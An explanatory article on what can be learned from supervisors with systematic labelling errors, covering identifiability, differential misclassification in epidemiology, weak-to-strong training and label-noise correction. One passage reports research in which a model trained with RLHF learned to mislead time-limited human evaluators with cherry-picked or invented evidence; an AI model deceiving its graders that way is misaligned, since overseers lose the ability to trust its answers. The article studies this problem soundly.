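# What can be learned from a supervisor whose errors are systematic

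## Supervisors, targets and what it means to recover one

In supervised learning, a model learns from labelled examples. The supervisor, which can be a person or another model, supplies the labels and sometimes gets them wrong. Random mistakes mostly cancel out when there are enough examples. Systematic mistakes are harder to deal with, because a supervisor that repeatedly mislabels the same kind of case creates a pattern in the labels, and a model that learns the labels well can learn that pattern too.

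The problem is older than machine learning. *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018), a survey of how economists determine what can be learned from data, credits the first recognisably modern treatment to Ragnar Frisch, who wrote in 1934 about regressions with badly measured variables. The problem matters for AI because developers now train models on work that human checkers, or the smaller models used in their place, cannot always judge.

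### A grader whom long answers fool

A grader reads answers to questions and marks each one correct or incorrect. Long, fluent answers fool this grader more often than short ones do. The input, X, is the question, the answer and anything about them that a model could use. The target, Y, is the correct verdict, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The supervisor label, Ỹ, is the verdict the grader gives. Someone then trains a model, the student, on many cases marked by the grader. The trainer wants the student to predict Y, but the only labels in the training data are Ỹ.

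Suppose that the grader marks short answers perfectly and approves every correct long answer, but also half of the wrong ones.

Real graders are more complicated than this. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked participants to read a language model's explanation of its answer and estimate the chance that the answer was right. Longer explanations raised their confidence even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. But *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) estimates that people catch a wrong answer 54% of the time when it is of medium length, 31% when it is long and 25% when it is short, so the catch rate does not consistently rise or fall with length. Automated graders also differ from one another. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three language models favoured longer answers when acting as judges, a fourth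 leaned towards shorter ones, and a fifth was close to neutral.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) describes the nearest real counterpart to the invented grader. Evaluators had three minutes to check a model's answer to a question about a long passage, and their verdicts were compared with those of readers who had no time limit. They checked answers from a model before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. On questions that the model answered wrongly both times, the share of wrong answers that evaluators approved rose from 41.0% to 65.1% in one version of the experiment. The model had become better at arguing for its wrong answers, sometimes with cherry-picked or invented evidence. A grader's error rate can therefore change with the answers being graded.

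### What "correlated with the task" means

People often loosely describe such errors as correlated with the task, meaning that the chance of an error depends on the input, on the truth, or on the errors of other supervisors. The long-answer grader's chance of error depends on the input, because length matters, and on the truth, because the grader mismarks only wrong answers. A second grader in the same hurry would probably pass many of the same bad answers, so the two graders' errors would depend on each other.

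An average error rate does not show whether errors are systematic. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) tested a language-model judge against an answer key built to contain no annotation errors. The judge got 4.72% of its verdicts wrong, but those errors leaned towards acceptance and clustered on particular questions.

Some notation makes the dependence exact. Let η(x) be the chance that an answer with description x is right, P(Y = 1 | X = x), and let η̃(x) be the chance that the grader approves it, P(Ỹ = 1 | X = x). (A chance strictly between 0 and 1 makes sense because x is only a description, and of two answers that fit it one may be right and the other wrong.) Let ρ₁(x) be the chance that the grader rejects a right answer and ρ₀(x) the chance that the grader approves a wrong one. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels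 with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, start from the identity

η̃(x) = (1 − ρ₁(x)) · η(x) + ρ₀(x) · (1 − η(x)).

A grader's approval rate includes both the right answers and the wrong answers it approves. If 40% of long answers are right, the invented grader approves all of those and half of the wrong ones, which is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 70% of long answers.

With more than two possible labels, the pair of error rates becomes a table T(x), whose entries give the chance that an input x of true class i receives label j. Berthon, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Confidence Scores Make Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning Possible*, point out that the problem gets much harder when this table varies with x. For K classes, the table then consists of K² unknown functions of an input that may have thousands of dimensions, rather than K² fixed numbers.

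### More labels and better labels

Now suppose an observer sees only the marks, and the grader has approved 70% of the long answers. There are two different reasons why the observer may fail to learn how many of those answers are right.

One source of error is the small sample. With 100 marks, the estimate of 70% has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points. With 10,000, the standard error falls to about half a point, and enough marks can make it as small as we like.

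The other reason is that different combinations of answer accuracy and grader error can produce the same approval rate. Perhaps 70% of the long answers are right and the grader never errs, or perhaps 40% are right and the grader approves half of the wrong ones, as in the invented case. The expected approval rate is exactly 70% either way, so collecting more marks doesn't help distinguish the two.

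Tjalling Koopmans gave this distinction its standard form in economics in 1949 and coined the word "identifiability" for it. *A general theory of identification* (Basse and Bojinov, 2020) distinguishes statistical inference, which concerns how to learn from data, from identification, which concerns what can be learned from the data at all. Manski (2026) writes in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* that more data of the same kind cannot solve an identification problem, though better data may ease it. An expert's verdicts on a few hundred of the long answers would be better data in this sense.

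Three definitions follow. Two accounts of the world are observationally equivalent if they predict exactly the same observed data. A quantity is identifiable if the distribution of the observed data, together with the assumptions, fixes its value uniquely. The identified set contains every value of the quantity that is compatible with the observed data and the assumptions. In notation, let m be a full account of how often answers are right and how the grader errs, P_m the distribution of (X, Ỹ) that m predicts, θ(m) the value m gives to the quantity of interest, and P the distribution actually observed. Then, among the accounts that the assumptions allow:

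- m and m′ are observationally equivalent when P_m = P_m′;
- θ is identifiable when P_m = P_m′ always implies θ(m) = θ(m′);
- the identified set is {θ(m) : P_m = P}.

Under these definitions, what can be recovered from the same marks depends on the assumptions about the grader. Suppose a grader approves 70% of long answers, and the target is the share of them that are right. If the grader approves every right answer and at most half of the wrong ones, that share lies between 40% and 70%, and this interval is the identified set. Without the cap of one half, the lower end falls to 0%, since the answers could all be wrong and the grader could still be approving 70% of them. If the grader may also reject right answers, any share from 0% to 100% fits.

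An observer can learn something without determining the whole account. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Temporal Observation Protocols* (2026) counts a quantity as identified whenever all the observationally equivalent accounts agree on its value, however much they disagree about other quantities. Whether the observations are enough therefore depends on which quantity someone wants.

### What counts as recovering the target

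The most ambitious goal is to recover the probability η(x) for every x. Together with the mix of cases, it determines everything else one might ask about Y. Rearranging the identity above gives η = (η̃ − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁), provided the two error rates sum to less than 1. η̃ comes from the marks, but the error rates have to come from somewhere else.

Often it is enough to make a good decision in each case, approving an answer if it is more likely right than wrong. Statisticians call this rule the Bayes classifier. *Classification with imperfect training labels* (2018) compares it with a "corrupted" version, which applies the same cut-off of one half to η̃. Menon and colleagues prove that the two rules coincide however the error rate varies with the input, so long as it stays below one half and is the same for right and wrong answers. If an answer has a 40% chance of being right and the grader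 misjudges such answers 30% of the time, the chance of approval is 46%, which is still below one half, so both rules reject the answer. The result assumes unlimited data and a student flexible enough to represent any rule. It does not cover the long-answer grader, which errs only on wrong answers. With that grader, a 40% chance of being right becomes a 70% chance of approval, and a student that has learned the marks perfectly will approve answers it should reject.

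The guarantee also holds only for a cut-off of one half. Suppose a hospital will act on an answer only if it is at least 80% likely to be right. Two answers each have a 70% chance of approval. If the grader's error rate is 30% on the first and 10% on the second, their chances of being right are 100% and 75%. Only the first meets the hospital's cut-off, but the hospital cannot tell from the grader's marks which answer that is.

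Ranking cases from most to least likely right is a separate target. Take an answer that is 90% likely to be right, on a subject where the grader errs 40% of the time, and another that is 70% likely to be right, where the grader errs 5% of the time. Their chances of approval are 58% and 68%. Both exceed 50%, so both decisions are correct, but the order is reversed. Menon and colleagues recover the ranking under extra conditions, chiefly that errors are most common on the cases that are truly doubtful and become rarer as cases get clearer. The ranking can also be right when many of the decisions are wrong, as happens among long answers alone, where the invented grader's approval rate rises steadily with the chance of being right. Recovering either the decisions or the ranking therefore doesn't guarantee recovering the other, though both require less than the full probability.

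A developer choosing between two models may only need to know which is better. If both write long answers, and are right 40% and 50% of the time, the grader approves 70% and 75% of their answers. Both scores are far too high and the gap has halved, but the better model still scores higher. However, the model that is right 40% of the time also scores ten points higher than a model that writes short answers and is right 60% of the time. *AudioJudge* (2025) reports a benign case of length bias. Automated judges of spoken replies preferred longer ones, but the ranking of systems held up because the preference mostly affected near-ties and favoured no particular system.

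*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) reports a less benign case. It compares rules that assign each answer a probability of being correct, using the Brier score, which is the mean squared gap between that probability and the label (lower is better). The grader accepted an answer only if it exactly matched an entry in a reference list. It rejected 48 of 115 correct answers and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. The rules selected using the grader's labels beat the model's raw stated confidence by 0.239 when scored on those labels, but were worse by 0.103 when scored on human labels for the same answers. On fresh questions they were worse by only 0.017, too little to distinguish from zero, so the size of the reversal should not be taken as typical.

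The algebra behind it is general, however. If rules a and b give answer i the probabilities pₐᵢ and p_bᵢ, the grader's score for the answer is sᵢ and its weight is wᵢ, then grading errors shift the difference between the two rules' Brier scores by

−2 Σ wᵢ (pₐᵢ − p_bᵢ)(sᵢ − Yᵢ).

An error doesn't affect the choice between the two rules if it falls on an answer where they agree, but errors that consistently fall where one rule is less confident add up. Two graders with the same error rate can therefore lead to opposite choices.

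The least demanding goal is to recover a single average, such as the share of all answers that are right. An estimate of it can be right by luck. Suppose 60% of long answers and 60% of short ones are right, but a grader approves 70% of the long and 50% of the short. With equal numbers of each, the overall approval rate is 60%, which is correct, but comparing a model that writes long answers with one that writes short answers would show a false 20-point gap. An average also depends on the mix of cases. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) studied judges that favour the more informative-looking of two answers. Their accuracy exceeded 65% when that cue was misleading in 32% of cases, but dropped to slightly above chance when it was misleading in half of them.

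### Weak-to-strong training

In weak-to-strong training, the supervisor is itself a model and the student is a more capable one. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proposed the set-up at OpenAI as a stand-in for a future in which people must supervise systems that outstrip them. They fine-tune a small pretrained model on correct labels and have it label a fresh set of examples. They then fine-tune a large pretrained model, the student, on those labels. For comparison, they also fine-tune the large model on correct labels, and its performance sets the ceiling. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is

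PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

With a supervisor at 60% accuracy, a student at 70% and a ceiling of 80%, PGR is 10/20, or 0.5. A student that matches its supervisor scores 0, one that reaches the ceiling scores 1, and one that does worse than its supervisor gets a negative score.

Burns and colleagues describe the weak model's errors as instance-dependent, and as a bias whose form nobody knows in advance. The weak model is therefore similar to the long-answer grader, with the added difficulty that no one can say which feature of the input biases it the way length biases the grader.

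PGR is calculated from average scores, so it measures recovery in the least demanding sense. On a test with equal numbers of short and long answers, a student that is right 70% of the time on both has the same PGR as one that is right on every short answer and 40% of the long ones. The second student may have fully copied its supervisor's weakness. PGR is also sensitive to small changes in accuracy when the gap is narrow. With a supervisor at 78% and a ceiling of 80%, one percentage point changes it by 0.5. A high PGR on one test also may not carry over to other settings. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that AI agents searching for better training methods raised PGR on small models to 0.97, from the 0.23 that human researchers had reached. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, that gain vanished in production.

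Computing PGR requires correct labels, both to set the ceiling and to score the models, and a real overseer of a superhuman system would not have them. Burns and colleagues give two further reasons their experiments may overstate how well the method works. Their large models were pretrained on a great deal of competent human work, which may have made the right behaviour unusually easy to draw out. A small model's errors may also be hard for a large model to imitate, whereas a future system will probably be able to predict in detail how people judge, including where they go wrong.

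## Errors that depend on the case and errors that do not

Epidemiologists, who study patterns of disease in populations, have dealt with unreliable labels for decades. They rarely know for certain who breathed in a harmful dust or who has a disease, so they rely on questionnaires, tests and death certificates, all of which contain mistakes. They usually want to compare two groups, and how the mistakes affect the comparison depends largely on whether the mistakes occur at the same rate in both groups.

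### Sensitivity and specificity

A yes-or-no measurement can go wrong in two ways, so describing its accuracy takes two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of truly positive cases it marks positive, and specificity is the share of truly negative cases it marks negative. For a grader of answers, sensitivity is the share of right answers the grader approves (1 − ρ₁ in the earlier notation), and specificity is the share of wrong answers it rejects (1 − ρ₀).

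Error is nondifferential with respect to another variable if sensitivity and specificity are the same at every value of that variable, and differential otherwise. *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes* (Cappelleri and Chambers, 2021) applies this definition to drug trials in which a questionnaire classifies patients as having responded to treatment or not. The error is nondifferential if the questionnaire has the same sensitivity and specificity for patients on the drug as for patients on the placebo.

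*Information bias*, a chapter from the International Agency for Research on Cancer, describes how differential error arises. People with cancer may search their memories for an explanation and so report past exposures more fully than healthy people do. Errors in diagnosis can also be differential. Women who work night shifts may attend breast screening less often, and doctors would then miss more of their cancers. The second example is closer to training on a supervisor's labels, because the error is in the outcome being predicted.

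### What equal error rates do to a comparison

Suppose that a grader marks the answers of two models, A and B, with sensitivity s and specificity c for both. If a model is right with probability p, the grader approves its answers at the rate

p̃ = s·p + (1 − c)·(1 − p) = (1 − c) + (s + c − 1)·p.

This is the earlier identity for the approval rate, with the terms in p collected on the right. Subtracting B's rate from A's removes the constant 1 − c, which leaves

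p̃_A − p̃_B = (s + c − 1)·(p_A − p_B).

Suppose A is right 60% of the time and B 40%, and the grader has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8. The grader then approves 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 62% of A's answers and 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 48% of B's. The true difference of 20 points shrinks to 14, which is 0.7 × 20.

The factor s + c − 1 is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one who approves right and wrong answers equally often. It is negative only if the grader approves wrong answers more often than right ones. An imperfect grader who approves right answers more often than wrong ones shrinks the difference but doesn't reverse it. Epidemiologists call this attenuation, or bias toward the null, where the null is the value that means no difference.

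In a hypothetical trial that Cappelleri and Chambers work through, 80% of patients respond to the drug and 40% to the placebo, a ratio of 2. If the questionnaire misses the same share of responders in both groups and never counts a non-responder as a responder, the ratio stays at 2 however many it misses, although the difference in percentage points shrinks. If it finds every responder but also counts 5% of non-responders as responders, the ratio falls to 1.88.

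Anyone who knows s and c can solve the formula for the true rate. Cappelleri and Chambers did this for a trial of sildenafil (Viagra), using a sensitivity of 0.97 and a specificity of 0.88 from an earlier validation study. On the questionnaire, 48% of men on the drug and 14% of those on the placebo had counted as responders. The corrected figures were 43% and 2%, so the difference grew from 34 points to about 40 and the ratio from 3.5 to 18.8. Nearly all of the apparent responders on the placebo were probably false positives.

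Cappelleri and Chambers' second correction worked less well. It used a looser definition of response, for which sensitivity was 0.74 and specificity 0.73 in another validation study. With those rates, the questionnaire should mark at most 74% of any group as responders, but it had marked 76% of the men on the drug, so the correction produced a negative number of non-responders. The two-point difference could easily be chance in a group of 112 men. They raised the sensitivity to 0.76 to make the figures possible, but the corrected response rate on the drug was then 99.8%, which is hard to believe. The correction needs accurate error rates, and rates measured in one group of people may not hold in another.

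### What unequal error rates do

Now suppose the grader dislikes something about A's style. For A's answers only, sensitivity falls to 0.6 and specificity rises to 0.9. The grader approves 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 40% of A's answers and still approves 48% of B's, so the better model scores eight points lower than the worse one.

With separate error rates for each model, and J standing for s + c − 1, the observed difference becomes

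p̃_A − p̃_B = J_A·p_A − J_B·p_B + (c_B − c_A).

The last term doesn't depend on how good either model is, so it can create a gap between two equally good models. Differential error can also exaggerate a real gap. If the grader keeps the original rates for A but has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9 for B, the approval rates are 62% and 38%, and a true gap of 20 points looks like 24. Fosgate (2006) notes in *Non-differential measurement error does not always bias diagnostic likelihood ratios* that the direction of bias from differential error cannot be predicted. The formula shows why, since the direction depends on four error rates that the observer usually doesn't know.

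In the last example, the grader misjudges exactly 14% of each model's answers, so equal overall error rates don't show that the error is nondifferential. Unequal rates don't show that it is differential, either. In the first example, the grader treated both models alike but misjudged 14% of A's answers and 16% of B's, because B gave more wrong answers and the grader was worse at judging those.

*How far from non-differential does exposure or disease misclassification have to be* points out that error can still mislead when it is nearly nondifferential. Rare outcomes make this worse. Suppose a checker looks for dangerous outputs from two models, each of which produces them 1% of the time. The checker catches every one, but also raises a false alarm on 1% of the first model's safe outputs and 2% of the second's. The checker therefore flags about 2% of the first model's outputs and 3% of the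 second's, so a one-percentage-point difference in specificity makes the second model look about 50% more dangerous when the two are equally dangerous.

Trials guard against differential error by blinding, which means hiding each patient's treatment from the people who assess the patients. More, Bampidis and colleagues (2024) call blinding essential in *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies*, written for the European Food Safety Authority. Hiding the model's name from a grader serves the same purpose, but the grader still has to read the answer and will see how long and fluent it is.

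### Related errors in two measurements

So far only one of the two variables has contained errors, but when both do, it also matters whether the errors are related. *A weighting method for simultaneous adjustment for confounding and joint exposure-outcome misclassifications* (Penning de Vries, van Smeden and Groenwold, 2020) defines the errors in two measurements as independent if, given the true values of both variables and the person's background characteristics, the result of one measurement gives no information about the result of the other. Otherwise the errors are dependent. Dependence is separate from whether either error is differential.

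Kristensen (1992), in *Bias from nondifferential but dependent misclassification of exposure and outcome*, showed that dependent errors can bias an association away from the null even when each error is nondifferential. For example, suppose that of 1,000 people, 200 work under stress and 200 sleep badly, and the two are unrelated, so 40 people have both problems. A questionnaire asks about both. A cross-section of 100 people says yes to every question, and everyone else answers truthfully.

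Each answer taken alone has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0.9, and those rates don't depend on the other variable. But 280 people now report stress, 280 report bad sleep and 136 report both. Bad sleep appears in 49% of those who report stress and in 20% of those who don't. The yes-sayers account for all of this 29-point difference. If the same number of false answers had fallen independently on the two questions, the difference would have been zero.

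Researchers who rely on questionnaires know about this risk. *Challenges and pitfalls in analyzing, reporting, and interpreting health effects* lists it among the exceptions to bias toward the null. *Work-life conflict and associations with work- and nonwork-related factors*, which reports a Swiss survey, acknowledges that the same people might over-report both conflict and ill health, but argues that this is unlikely because similar associations appeared for every health outcome. That argument is weaker than it looks, because people who over-report everything would also produce similar associations for every outcome.

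Penning de Vries and colleagues show how far such errors can move a result. Starting from data on 33,007 heart attack survivors, they compared statin users with non-users. They measured the odds ratio, which is the odds of a second heart attack in one group divided by the odds in the other, so 1 means no association. With correct records it was 0.573, in favour of statins. When they simulated errors in both the treatment and outcome records, it rose to 1.120. Correcting only the outcome records lowered it to 0.934, and correcting both restored 0.573. The simulated errors were differential as well as dependent, so the example doesn't show how much the dependence alone changed the result.

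The same thing can happen when one supervisor supplies two judgements. If a grader who is impressed by an answer marks it both "well argued" and "correct", good argument will appear to predict correctness in the data, even if it doesn't. Two graders marking the same answer can also make related errors, which affects how far their agreement can be trusted.

### Exceptions to bias toward the null

Even nondifferential, independent errors don't always shrink an association. The attenuation formula assumes two categories. Dosemeci, Wacholder and Lubin (1990) gave examples with more than two categories in *Does nondifferential misclassification of exposure always bias a true effect*. In some, the estimate for a middle category moved away from the null, and in others the whole trend changed direction.

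Suppose, for example, that three groups of 1,000 workers have no, low and high exposure to a dust, and that 10%, 15% and 40% of them fall ill. The records wrongly place 300 of the highly exposed workers in the low group, regardless of who is ill. The low group now has 1,300 workers, and 270 of them, or 21%, are ill. Its excess risk over the unexposed group has roughly doubled, from 5 percentage points to 11. If the records instead place those 300 workers in the unexposed group, the illness rate there rises to 17%, above the low group's 15%, so a low dose of dust appears to protect people.

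Labels with several levels have the same problem. Suppose two models each produce 30% adequate answers, but the first produces 50% excellent answers and the second 20%. If a grader marks 40% of each model's excellent answers as adequate, the grader will report 50% adequate answers from the first model and 38% from the second, even though the true rates are equal.

Fosgate found that random noise could reverse what a test result indicates, using real data from a blood test for brucellosis in cattle and water buffalo. A result's likelihood ratio is its frequency in infected animals divided by its frequency in uninfected ones. Fosgate sorted the results into four categories and then added random noise to the underlying readings, drawn in the same way for infected and uninfected animals. Without noise, the likelihood ratio for the second-highest category was 3.3. With the most noise simulated,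 it was 0.37, so the same result had become evidence against infection. Most uninfected animals had low readings, and the noise raised enough of them to increase the number of uninfected animals in that category from 17 to 99.

IARC and *Proper interpretation of non-differential misclassification effects* (Jurek, Greenland and colleagues, 2005) both warn that sorting a noisy score into categories can also turn nondifferential error into differential error. Suppose that a grader scores answers out of 100, is off by up to ten points in either direction, and passes anything above 50. If one model's failing answers deserve about 45 and another's deserve about 20, only the first model's failures will sometimes pass. The pass/fail labels then have different error rates for the two models, even though the noise in the scores is the same. Many training labels are judgements of degree that someone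 has converted to yes or no, so differential error of this kind is probably common.

Bias toward the null also describes an average over many repetitions of a study, and any single study may overestimate the effect. Jurek and colleagues simulated studies of 10,000 people, half of them exposed to something that raises the risk of disease from 1% to 1.5%. Their measure of exposure had a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.8. The estimated risk ratio averaged 1.28, below the true 1.5. But 19% of the studies overestimated the ratio, and 9% put it below 1, which would make the harmful exposure look protective. When the baseline risk was 10%, which made cases ten times as common, neither error occurred in any noticeable share of studies.

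*Things Don't Always Go as Expected* (Whitcomb and Naimi, 2020) compares the result of each simulated study with the result perfect measurement would have given. When specificity was perfect and sensitivity was 0.95, measurement errors pushed the estimate upwards in 46% of studies, even though the average bias was slightly downwards. This hardly matters for a student trained on a million labels, but it matters more for someone who compares two models on a few hundred questions and assumes that, because the grader is imperfect, the real gap must be larger than the observed one.

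### From groups of patients to inputs

A student faces the same problem as the group comparison, but with every possible input x in place of the two groups. If the supervisor's error is nondifferential with respect to the whole input, then ρ₀ and ρ₁ are the same for every x, and machine-learning researchers call the error class-conditional noise. If the error is differential with respect to any part of the input, they call it instance-dependent noise.

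Under class-conditional noise, the same identity becomes

η̃(x) = ρ₀ + (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)·η(x),

which is the attenuation formula again, since 1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁ equals sensitivity plus specificity minus one. As long as that factor is positive, every difference between two inputs shrinks in the same proportion, and a student that learns η̃ perfectly will rank all inputs correctly.

The student's decisions may still be wrong. If the supervisor has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, an answer that is 45% likely to be right has a 51.5% chance of approval, so a student that accepts anything with an approval chance above 0.5 will accept it. All the mistaken decisions fall on answers between 43% and 50% likely to be right, and raising the student's cut-off from 0.5 to 0.55 removes them. Choosing that cut-off requires knowing the supervisor's sensitivity and specificity. Under instance-dependent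 noise, both vary with the input, so there may be no single cut-off that works for every input.

Whether an error is differential depends on the variable in question. The grader who passes half of all long wrong answers makes differential errors with respect to length. The same grader's errors are nondifferential between two models that write only long answers, which is why the measured gap between such models halved but kept its sign.

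A supervisor's error rate can also vary with a feature the supervisor ignores. Suppose a grader passes half of long wrong answers and no short ones, whatever the subject. If 80% of wrong answers about law are long, and 20% of wrong answers about arithmetic are, the grader will pass 40% of the wrong answers in law and 10% in arithmetic. Equal error rates across a few chosen features therefore don't establish that the noise is class-conditional, because the rate may vary with a feature that wasn't checked.

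### Health cost in place of health need

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes a real system with this problem. American hospitals used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments to people with complex needs. The target was health need, but no database records that, so the developers trained the algorithm to predict the cost of each patient's care, reasonably assuming that sicker people cost more.

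At one large hospital, the researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for the Black patients cost $1,801 less per year on average. They had less access to care, and doctors may also have treated them differently. Sensitivity and specificity don't apply directly because cost is an amount, not a yes or no, but the error is differential in the same sense because the label depended on race among patients with equal need.

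The algorithm did not use race as an input, and it predicted cost about equally well for both groups. It had learned its label accurately, including the label's error. The hospital automatically considered patients for the programme if they scored above a cut-off. At that cut-off, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8. Black patients made up 17.7% of those above the cut-off. This share rose to 46.5% when the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally sick.

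A count of chronic conditions is also an imperfect measure of need. It comes from medical records, and doctors cannot record an illness in someone they never see, so the count may understate how sick the Black patients were. When Obermeyer and colleagues looked at blood pressure and laboratory results, which depend less on a doctor's diagnosis, they again found that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score.

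They then trained new models in the same way on different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions.

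## When one supervisor's labels fit more than one target

Obermeyer and colleagues could measure the error in the cost label because the hospital's records also held diagnoses and laboratory results. Most trainers have only the supervisor's labels. How much those labels reveal about the target depends on what the trainer can assume about the error rates in the identity

η̃(x) = (1 − ρ₁(x)) · η(x) + ρ₀(x) · (1 − η(x)).

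As before, η(x) is the chance that an answer is right, η̃(x) is the chance that the supervisor approves it, and ρ₁(x) and ρ₀(x) are the supervisor's error rates on right and wrong answers. Unlimited labels determine η̃(x) exactly, but that gives only one equation at each x for the three unknowns η(x), ρ₁(x) and ρ₀(x).

### Constant error rates

Under class-conditional noise, ρ₀ and ρ₁ are fixed numbers, and the identity becomes the straight line given earlier:

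η̃(x) = ρ₀ + (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁) · η(x).

The ranking stays the same as long as ρ₀ + ρ₁ is below 1, because the line then slopes upwards. If the sum is above 1, the line slopes downwards and the ranking reverses.

The labels alone do not determine which way the line slopes. If the right and wrong answers were swapped, a grader who rejects 80% of right answers and approves 90% of wrong ones would produce the same labels as a grader who rejects 10% of right answers and approves 20% of wrong ones does without the swap. Requiring the two error rates to sum to less than 1 (ρ₀ + ρ₁ < 1) rules out the first of these graders, but this is an assumption, though usually a mild one.

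Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, express the survival of rankings through the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Let α be the share of approved answers that are wrong and β the share of rejected answers that are right. Then

AUC against the labels = (1 − α − β) · (AUC against the target) + (α + β)/2.

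With α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, a student whose true AUC is 0.9 has an AUC of only 0.78 against the labels. But the student with the highest AUC against the labels also has the highest against the target, so a trainer can choose between students without knowing α or β. Balanced error, the average of the error rates on the two classes, also preserves the ranking of students. Menon and colleagues show that essentially no other classification measure does so when the amounts of contamination are arbitrary.

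Ordinary accuracy does require the error rates, because they determine the student's cut-off. Putting η = 1/2 into the straight line gives the general formula:

ρ₀ + (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)/2 = (1 + ρ₀ − ρ₁)/2.

With ρ₀ = 0.2 and ρ₁ = 0.1, the corrected cut-off is 0.55, as in the earlier example. It stays at one half only when the two error rates are equal.

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, derive this cut-off and give two training methods for a trainer who knows the rates. One method weights mistakes on approved and rejected answers differently, which moves the student's cut-off to the right place. The other changes the loss, the penalty that training attaches to each prediction. Write ℓ₁ for the penalty that a prediction deserves if the answer is right, and ℓ₀ for the penalty it deserves if the answer is wrong. The corrected penalty is

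- ((1 − ρ₀)·ℓ₁ − ρ₁·ℓ₀) / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁) when the grader approves the answer;
- ((1 − ρ₁)·ℓ₀ − ρ₀·ℓ₁) / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁) when the grader rejects it.

If ρ₀ = 0.2 and ρ₁ = 0.1, the grader approves a right answer 90% of the time, so the average penalty is 0.9 × (0.8ℓ₁ − 0.1ℓ₀)/0.7 + 0.1 × (0.9ℓ₀ − 0.2ℓ₁)/0.7, which equals ℓ₁. The same calculation for a wrong answer gives ℓ₀, so the grader's errors cancel on average. However, the training signal is noisier, because dividing by 1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁ magnifies chance variation, and the trainer needs more labels as that number approaches zero. On a synthetic dataset with 40% of the labels corrupted, the methods still reached more than 88% accuracy.

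### Anchor points

A trainer who doesn't know the rates may be able to infer them from the labels on anchor points, which are inputs whose true class is certain. If an answer is certainly right, η = 1 and the identity reduces to η̃ = 1 − ρ₁. If it is certainly wrong, η = 0 and η̃ = ρ₀.

With constant rates, the trainer needs to know only that anchor points exist. Because η̃ rises with η, they must be the inputs with the highest and lowest chances of approval, so

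ρ₁ = 1 − max η̃ and ρ₀ = min η̃.

If the probability of approval ranges from 20% to 90%, the grader approves 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. The trainer can then solve for η at every input.

If error rates are constant but there are no anchor points, the labels fit more than one target. A grader who never errs could also produce approval chances between 20% and 90%, if the worst answer has a 20% chance of being right and the best has a 90% chance. Any ρ₀ from 0 to 0.2 fits the labels with any ρ₁ from 0 to 0.1, since each pair implies values of η between 0 and 1. Assuming anchor points means choosing the pair with the highest error rates, ρ₀ = 0.2 and ρ₁ = 0.1.

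In *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise*, Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2013) extend earlier work by Scott, Blanchard and Handy, using an equivalent condition they call mutual irreducibility. It requires that the pool of right answers not be a blend of the pool of wrong answers and something else, or the reverse. They prove that if approved and rejected answers differ at all, exactly one account of the labels satisfies both this condition and the requirement that most labels are correct in the sense above. That account has more label noise, and greater separation between the two classes, than any other account that fits.

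The theorem also implies that labels can never refute the condition, since some account that satisfies it fits any set of labels. But the condition can be false, for instance when the two classes follow bell curves of different widths, because the wider curve is then a mixture of the narrower one and another distribution. Blanchard and colleagues defend the condition by proving that it is the only choice open to a recovery rule with four properties: the rule works for every pair of distinct distributions, treats the classes symmetrically, gives noise estimates that change continuously with the true noise, and recovers the same classes again after a little more mixing. That is a good reason to prefer the condition as a general convention, but it isn't evidence that the condition holds for a particular grader.

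Anchor points are plausible for arithmetic, where some answers are plainly right, but less plausible for essays on contested questions. Suppose ρ₀ = 0.2 and ρ₁ = 0.1, but even the best answers are only 95% likely to be right. The highest approval chance is then 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.95 = 86.5%, so the trainer will estimate ρ₁ as 13.5% instead of 10%, however many labels there are.

Estimating the extremes from a finite sample is harder still. Blanchard and colleagues mislabelled images of handwritten 3s and 8s so that 10% of the images under one label and 25% of those under the other were wrong. Calculating the noise from the estimated extremes gave 11% and 6%. A method based on the trade-off between true and false positives came closer, giving 13% and 26%. Menon and colleagues' 2015 paper reports better results from the extremes. On a handwritten-digit task with flip rates of 0.2 and 0.4, a classifier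 using estimated rates misclassified 4.06% of clean test images, compared with 4.05% for one using the true rates.

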